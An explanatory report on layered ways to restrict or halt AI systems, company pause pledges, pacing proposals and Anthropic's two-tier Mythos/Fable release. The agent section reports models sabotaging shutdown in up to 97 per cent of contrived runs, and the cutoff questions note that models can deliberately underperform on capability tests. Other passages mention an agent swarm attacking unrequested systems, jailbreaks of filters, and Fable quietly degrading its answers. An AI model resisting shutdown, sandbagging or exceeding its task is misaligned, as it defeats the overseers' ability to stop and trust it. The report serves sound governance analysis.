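# Layered cutoffs for advanced AI: ways to restrict or halt deployment, and what they cost innovation

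## What a layered cutoff is and where an AI system can be stopped

A layered cutoff is a graded set of restrictions on an AI system, ranging from blocking single requests to full shutdown, applied at one or more points in the system's supply chain. Public debate more often uses "kill switch" or "stop button". The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch Act. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that these terms misleadingly suggest a single act that turns a machine off. People can intervene at many points in a modern AI service, and intervening at several of them leaves most of the service untouched.

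The different levels of cutoff matter because the same systems are both useful and dangerous. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can help both a security team looking for flaws in its own software and an intruder looking for flaws in somebody else's. If the only way to stop the intruder is to switch the model off, the security team loses it too. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

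### How a frontier model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Whoever holds a copy can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference, and for a frontier model it takes racks of specialised chips, so most users of closed models never hold the weights. They type into a chat application, or their employer's software sends requests through a programming interface, and the developer or a cloud company runs the model in a data centre and returns an answer. Requests usually arrive under an account, so the developer knows something about who is asking, though it knows its paying customers better than the people who use products those customers have built on the model.

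An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. It combines a model with a separate program that acts on the model's requests. When someone asks an agent to send an email, the model produces only a request, and the program, which holds the credentials (the passwords and digital keys) for the email account, sends the email. Perez emphasizes this division, which matters because the program is ordinary software. Revoking the credentials, closing the account or cutting the connection stops it, whatever the model produces. But the program and the model often run on servers belonging to different firms, and stopping one leaves the other running.

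### The layers

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early inventory of what a developer can do about a model already in use, from blocking individual users to destroying the model's files. Perez's map of an agentic system adds sites that other companies control, including the servers, processors and power supply. Combining the two gives six layers, ordered here roughly by how restrictive each is.

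| Layer | What stops | How fast | What else stops with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | One prompt or answer that a filter flags | Automatically, within the exchange | Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones |
| Ability | One function, such as using outside tools | On a change of settings; longer if the model needs retraining | Legitimate work that needs the function |
| Account or user group | All access for the people or agents concerned | At once, after somebody has identified them | Their harmless work, and any product that runs on the account |
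| Whole model | All new output from the developer's service | Quickly, once somebody has decided | Every application built on the model |
| Data centre | Everything on the affected machines | At once, if the operator cuts the power | Other models and other customers' work |
| Chip | Any model on the processor | With a renewable licence, when the licence runs out | All other computation on the processor |

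The usual tool at the top of the table is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues give malware and viral genome sequences as examples of what it might block. Its weakness is that users can jailbreak a model, which means prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards. Restrictions on abilities are less targeted. A developer can shorten the amount of text a model takes into account, stop customers from training it further, or prevent it from setting itself new sub-goals. The developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that this steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.

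An operator can restrict accounts with a blocklist, which shuts out known abusers, or an allowlist, which keeps chosen customers connected while everybody else loses access. Allowlists are the basis of tiered access, in which different groups get different versions or abilities of a model. The software company Salesforce sells a similar control for agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, after which it blocks the credentials the agent needs. Revoking a credential can also cut off the helpers an agent has created, because every credential derived from the revoked one becomes invalid too, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. The same work cites a statement by the chip maker NVIDIA that its system can quarantine an agent within milliseconds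 if it tries to leave its boundary. Salesforce and NVIDIA are describing their own products, and the figure in milliseconds covers only the mechanical part of a stop.

Throttling, which reduces a system's speed, user access or computing power without stopping it, can be combined with several of these layers. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, making autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old cap, leaving most customers with a slower service, but exempts customers it has approved beforehand, such as emergency services and energy firms. It lifts the cap some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking.

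Companies have withdrawn whole models before. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay over toxic output 16 hours after launch, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that produced falsehoods, after three days. Few other products depended on either model that early, so these cases are poor guides to the effects of withdrawing a model that thousands of firms have built into their work. O'Brien and colleagues expect that kind of shutdown to break customers' applications, drive some customers to competitors and, in certain industries, cause deaths. They recommend having an older or weaker model, or a system without AI, take over in the meantime. Shutting down or altering a model also makes it harder for researchers to reproduce results obtained with it, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024).

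Controls at the lower layers are cruder. Cutting the power stops the local machines but may destroy logs that investigators need. Governments today mostly control who may buy chips, not what the chips run, although some researchers have proposed processors that work only while someone keeps renewing a licence. Broader controls require less knowledge about the danger but cause more disruption when used. A classifier has to recognise a dangerous request among many harmless ones, while someone cutting the power to a building need not know which user, or even which model, is responsible.

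### Why downloaded weights escape most layers

These cutoffs all assume that the developer or its partners run the model. That assumption fails for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. After release, the company can no longer see who uses the model, limit access or roll back to an earlier version, and a fix reaches users only if they choose to install it. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their scheme, judging its restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them.

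Releasing a model's weights removes the upper layers because the user then controls the software around the model. The user can choose not to run an external filter, and a modest amount of further training can remove the refusals built into the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to disable safeguards. Developers can make this harder. In one experiment described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), removing text on biological hazards from a model's training data made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous abilities later as models protected by baseline methods applied after training. But the best tamper-resistant methods for making a model unlearn something withstand only several hundred steps of hostile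 retraining, and none of this work gives the developer a way to shut off a model after its weights are released.

Hardware is the remaining point of control. The largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A cloud company can still refuse to host a model, but it can't stop someone who owns enough chips. Open models also weaken cutoffs on closed ones. Advanced open models trail the closed frontier by only several months, according to the Singapore Consensus, so restricting a closed model may withhold an ability for about that long. Attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

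The same property protects people who depend on a model. According to Tse and colleagues, the benefits of open weights include letting organisations run models offline, keep sensitive data on their own premises and defend their networks without relying on a few closed providers. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the model if a company or government cuts off access by mistake.

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so a developer who plans to publish them has to limit access beforehand. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a text generator that is tiny by current standards. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model for fear of misuse and release only a much smaller version. It then published larger versions in stages. When it released the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence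 of misuse so far", which could mean either that the precaution worked or that it was unnecessary.

### Why an agent has no single plug

An agent in a hosted service is easier to reach than a downloaded model, but a halt tends to stop only part of it. Perez examines each place where a halt could be applied. If the provider stops the model from producing output, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer (the organisation using the agent) cuts off one tool, the program may retry it, use another tool or take a different route. If someone shuts down the program's server, someone else can restart the program on another machine. No halt recalls messages already sent or payments already made. These places also belong to different parties, including the model provider, the deployer, a cloud company and an electricity utility, and none of them can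 stop the whole agent.

An agent may interfere with its own shutdown. Perez cites contrived experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs in order to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless-looking scenarios, the rate of resistance was roughly 16 per cent, and nobody knows how often it occurs in ordinary use. In a documented case of the opposite fault, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Because of both faults, the stop has to sit outside the agent, where the agent can neither disable it nor decide whose orders are genuine.

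### False stops and missed stops

Even if a cutoff mechanism works perfectly, the decision whether to use it can go wrong in two ways. A false stop restricts a system that was safe enough, and a missed stop fails to restrict one that was not. Perez illustrates both with the red button beside an escalator.

In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee finally pressed the emergency stop button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly is also dangerous, because the abrupt stop can throw people off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Keeping the buttons obscure had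 reduced needless stops but made it more likely that nobody would press one in an emergency. Engineers eased this conflict a little with a "glide stop", which stops the steps gently when there is no emergency.

Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *H* the harm from failing to stop a dangerous system, and *C* the loss from stopping a safe one. Stopping is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If *H* is 99 times *C*, stopping is justified once the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent. A restriction that prevented the same harm but caused a tenth of the loss would be justified above about 0.1 per cent. This is the basic argument for using layers, with less disruptive restrictions applied on weak evidence and shutdown reserved for stronger evidence. But it is a large assumption that a restriction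 prevents the same harm, because a filter that attackers can jailbreak prevents less than a shutdown does. *p* and *H* are also hard to estimate, and O'Brien and colleagues list the high uncertainty of catastrophic risks among the main obstacles to recognising a threat at all.

### Five questions to ask of any cutoff

The hazard on an escalator is in plain view, and anyone may press the stop button. Hardly anything about stopping an AI system is as settled. Perez breaks the problem into four questions. A fifth, about returning the system to service, should be added because the losses from a stop depend on how long it lasts.

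- What can be stopped? This covers the layer, the speed and the damage that the stop itself may do. A chemical plant is the warning example, since an abrupt halt can release the very gas that the operators wanted to contain.
- Who may stop it? The company with its hand on the control may have no duty to act, and the official with the duty may have no control.
- On what evidence? The event or evidence that permits or requires a restriction is its trigger. O'Brien and colleagues would make some triggers automatic, for failures too fast for people, and leave others to human judgement. Perez adds a difficulty peculiar to AI, which is that a model can deliberately do badly on the tests meant to reveal its abilities.
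- Whose knowledge counts? On a railway the passenger who pulls the alarm and the controller who checks it both have a say. The developer of an AI model designs the tests, interprets them and profits if the model stays in use, while the banks and hospitals that may notice harm earlier cannot inspect the model.
- How does service resume? O'Brien and colleagues describe a sequence of repairing the model, testing the repair, perhaps having outsiders certify it, restoring access and reviewing what went wrong. Perez found no law in force that settles who may authorise the return, or on what evidence.

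## Company pledges to pause at a capability threshold, and proposals for a joint pause

The cutoffs described so far apply to models already in use. A developer can also act earlier by promising not to train or release its next model until certain safeguards are ready. Existing models keep running, so no hospital or bank loses a service it relies on. During the delay, the public goes without any benefits the next model would have brought, and the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead. Because the developer also controls the rule and the tests, the promise is only as reliable as the developer's willingness to accept those losses.

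Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

### The if-then rule of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rested on capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt should apply. The company tests its models for dangerous abilities and must pause if a model reaches a threshold without matching safeguards in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original commitment as a pause in both development and deployment whenever Anthropic could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level.

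One threshold in Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use biological or chemical weapons. The matching safeguards include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. A pause rule of this type therefore makes the finer layers a condition of release, and stops the model only if the developer cannot supply them.

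The rule does not restrict a company while its models are weak, and it sets the trigger before any revenue depends on the result. Both advantages depend on tests that give a clear result. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or stop a model too early. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. A model's ability to replicate autonomously, which had previously triggered stronger safeguards, now triggered further evaluation. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It gave a plausible reason for each change, but together the changes made the decision depend less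 on test results and more on the company's judgement.

After these revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the core promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

### What replaced the unilateral pause

Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) published on 24 February, ended that commitment, citing a collective action problem. The company argued that the danger to society depends on all frontier developers, so if one paused while the rest continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

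Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company won't commit to the recommendations unless others follow them. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that weighs the remaining risks of its models against their benefits. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to proceed. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

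Promises about delay remain in an appendix and depend on what competitors are doing. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists three scenarios.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
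| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and no more costly for Anthropic to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

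The table has no row for a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In that situation, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Because the first promise lapses once Anthropic loses its lead, a competitor can end the company's delay by catching up, whether or not anyone has made the model safer.

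"Highly capable" here refers only to models that can automate AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen therefore requires stronger protections but triggers neither promise to delay. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, their combined improvement is ninefold a year, and the doubled rate is 81-fold.

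In July 2026 Anthropic added that this second condition is not met when AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant. It reasons that a steady trend gives no sign of runaway acceleration. AI could therefore be doing a large part of the research without meeting the condition, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

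### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Pause rules briefly looked like an industry standard after sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce the promise.

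OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) share the if-then structure but differ in what happens once a model crosses a capability threshold.

| Clause | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
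| Before release | Keep up the listed protections and explain why benefits justify the remaining risk | At High, have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Have a governance body review a written safety case |
| During development | Delay in the first two scenarios above | At Critical, halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Tighten security, and review large internal deployments of models that can speed up AI research |
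| Who decides | Chief executive and safety officer, sometimes with board and trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group, under the oversight of a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| If rivals are less careful | No fixed promise to delay | May relax its requirements, if it confirms the change in risk, announces the adjustment and stays more protective than the rival | Presents some measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole |

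OpenAI's rule is the strictest as written, because it sets a level at which development halts regardless of who is ahead. But its last clause lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a competitor, and by 2026 all three companies had made some of their precautions depend on what others did.

A dispute in February 2026 showed that the wording leaves room for interpretation even when no competitor is involved. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against deception and sabotage by the model itself, and that the company had omitted them. The group said this broke SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high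 cyber ability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures. Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the trigger therefore depended on an estimate of that ability made by the company that wanted to release the model.

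### From separate pledges to joint pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed it, including some senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week later, a member of Congress put the number above 1,300 (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). The signatories wanted the means of slowing down to exist in case the world needed them, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the statement, saying that at some point AI development may accelerate so much that the world will have to pace it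 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would do better if they all cooperated. The standard solution is for each party to promise to cooperate if the others do. According to the legal publication Lawfare, one market-leading company has made such a promise, announcing that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

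In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for making such promises workable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

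Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
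- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others. Under the pacing Amodei describes, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He stresses that this does not mean halting training. In effect, each new level of capability would come with a checkpoint, whereas the 2023 pause rule could have led to an open-ended stop.

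In the same essay, Amodei says he thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive or act coherently, which left researchers little dangerous behaviour to study. Current models give them plenty, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment would greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the benefit of a pause depends on how much safety research people do during it. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, which implies that each year of delay would do serious harm by postponing those cures. Both figures are forecasts, and Amodei has a commercial interest in the technology.

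OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). President Trump and six AI companies followed on 29 September with a milder step, an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

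By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the last reason in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complaining that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who doubts that claim would want a stop rather than the speed limit Amodei proposes.

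### A pause by statute

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause work on advanced AI. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A new federal department would write the safety rules, review models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command.

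The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. The bill settles two matters that the company pledges leave open by setting a numerical trigger and giving an outside body control of the restart. But because the end of the pause depends on administrative steps, an administration that disliked the department could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, and one in a hurry could end it with weak rules.

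The permanent ban has a vaguer trigger. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify, so the ban might remove services that people use now. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it, including a researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

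### What a common limit should measure

A threshold in training operations is attractive because inspectors can check it against chips and electricity without interpreting a test. But it measures an input, not capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's worked example, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take a tenth as many in just over two years. A threshold fixed at 10^25 operations would then miss a model as capable as one it catches today.

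The compute threshold may already be in the wrong place. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than 10^26 operations, and many considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models may soon fit on clusters that nobody monitors. Another commenter replied that the disclosure covers only most of the models, and that the strongest may well have used more.

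In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a measure closer to ability. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Loss measures the result of the first stage. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word, loss is the average of −log *p* over a large body of text, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

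Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, although they help competitors see where the company stands (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's curve, and named three drawbacks. One is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,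 notes that its loss was also roughly the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between their losses would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, write that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so comply with the limit. The third drawback is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent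 incidents.

These objections count against using loss as the only measure. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary limit on loss would do some good, though less than other proposals, and they consider it harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case. The same criticism would apply to Anthropic's own policy, which requires a "strong argument" that risk is contained. Besides loss, Kaplan would measure a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is accelerating AI research.

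Companies can already report some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Nobody has yet settled what level of any of these measures should lead everyone to stop.

### Does a lone pause hand the lead to others?

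Anthropic's argument against pausing alone succeeds only if a lone pause would add more danger, by letting less careful companies take the lead, than it would remove by delaying the company's next model. That is most plausible when rivals are close behind and have much weaker safeguards. It is least plausible when the company has a long lead, which is why Anthropic still promises to delay in that case.

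Some evidence points the other way. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a pause by the leader should slow its followers somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Yet Karpf, a critic, described the company in September 2026 as winning the race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock market listing in preparation. Those sacrifices evidently did not ruin the company, but they are weak evidence of what a year-long pause would do.

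The withdrawal of the 2023 pledge makes later promises harder to believe. A joint pause requires every participant to believe the others, so a promise that a company can rewrite is a poor foundation for one.

Embedded evaluators could make such promises more credible, since they would see a secret training run that a published report might omit. But they would have to be present at every company near the frontier, because the others could not tell whether a company that refused them had paused. Developers outside the agreement are also a problem. If open-weight models are only several months behind, closed developers that pause together for longer than that would lose their lead, just as a company pausing alone would.

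A joint pause also looks much like a cartel. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, and the Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law, justified or not, already discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety. How serious this concern is depends partly on the design of the limit. A ceiling on capability lets trailing companies catch up while the leaders wait, whereas a limit on the rate of progress keeps companies in their current order, which benefits the leader. Amodei proposes limits on the rate and says that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. Karpf accepts that competition is dangerous but asks why the industry, and especially the company leading the race, should set the pace.

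Legislation would address both the cartel objection and the complaint about self-policing, since a legal limit binds every company in the country and needs no private agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with national legislation, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. Under a national limit, the United States would be pausing alone. It could do so without falling behind China for roughly as long as its lead lasts, or longer if China also agreed to slow down and each side could check that the other had.

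## Releasing one model in two tiers: Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

A pause keeps a new model from defenders as well as attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic tried something between a pause and a full release. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, only to selected defenders. Two months later it released a successor in two forms, a version for vetted partners and a public version that blocked many requests.

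### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

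Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before then. It planned to offer models of this class to the public only once it had filters that could block their most dangerous outputs. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

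On 2 June Anthropic extended Mythos access to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a press report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

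### One model behind two sets of controls

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Both run on the same underlying model but have different filters and different rules about who may hold an account, so the design restricts individual requests as well as groups of users. Because Anthropic keeps the weights, it can change what either group receives without retraining the model.

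A request to Fable 5 goes through the following steps, as Anthropic described them at launch:

1. Classifiers check the request and the model's output for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model.
2. If no classifier fires, Fable 5 answers about as well as Mythos 5 would.
3. If a classifier fires, it stops Fable 5 from responding. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice.
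4. Anthropic stores the exchange for 30 days, even for business customers. It uses the stored traffic to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests, and promises not to train models on it.

With the fallback, a blocked user gets a worse answer instead of none. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers who build their own products on Fable 5 have to plan for declined requests and choose a fallback themselves.

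At launch the safeguards rerouted requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This is an average over all users, and the rate differs widely between them. A biologist might trigger the classifiers all day, while someone drafting contracts might never do so.

As a further control, Fable 5 initially gave poorer answers, without telling users, when they asked for help with training frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the protests, including the objection that nobody could trust a model that became less capable without notice. A day after the launch, Anthropic gave way and began openly rerouting these requests to Opus 4.8, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Hidden restrictions make false stops harder to correct, because users can't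 report a block they don't know about.

Anthropic had outsiders attack the filters before launch. In more than 1,000 hours of testing under a reward scheme, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. Three days after the launch, a report of a narrower bypass led to the US order that took both models offline. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

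### The safety margin

A request for help with a security flaw rarely shows whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, based on how much they would help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks on a system, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
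| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, analysing malware | Allow, apart from errors |

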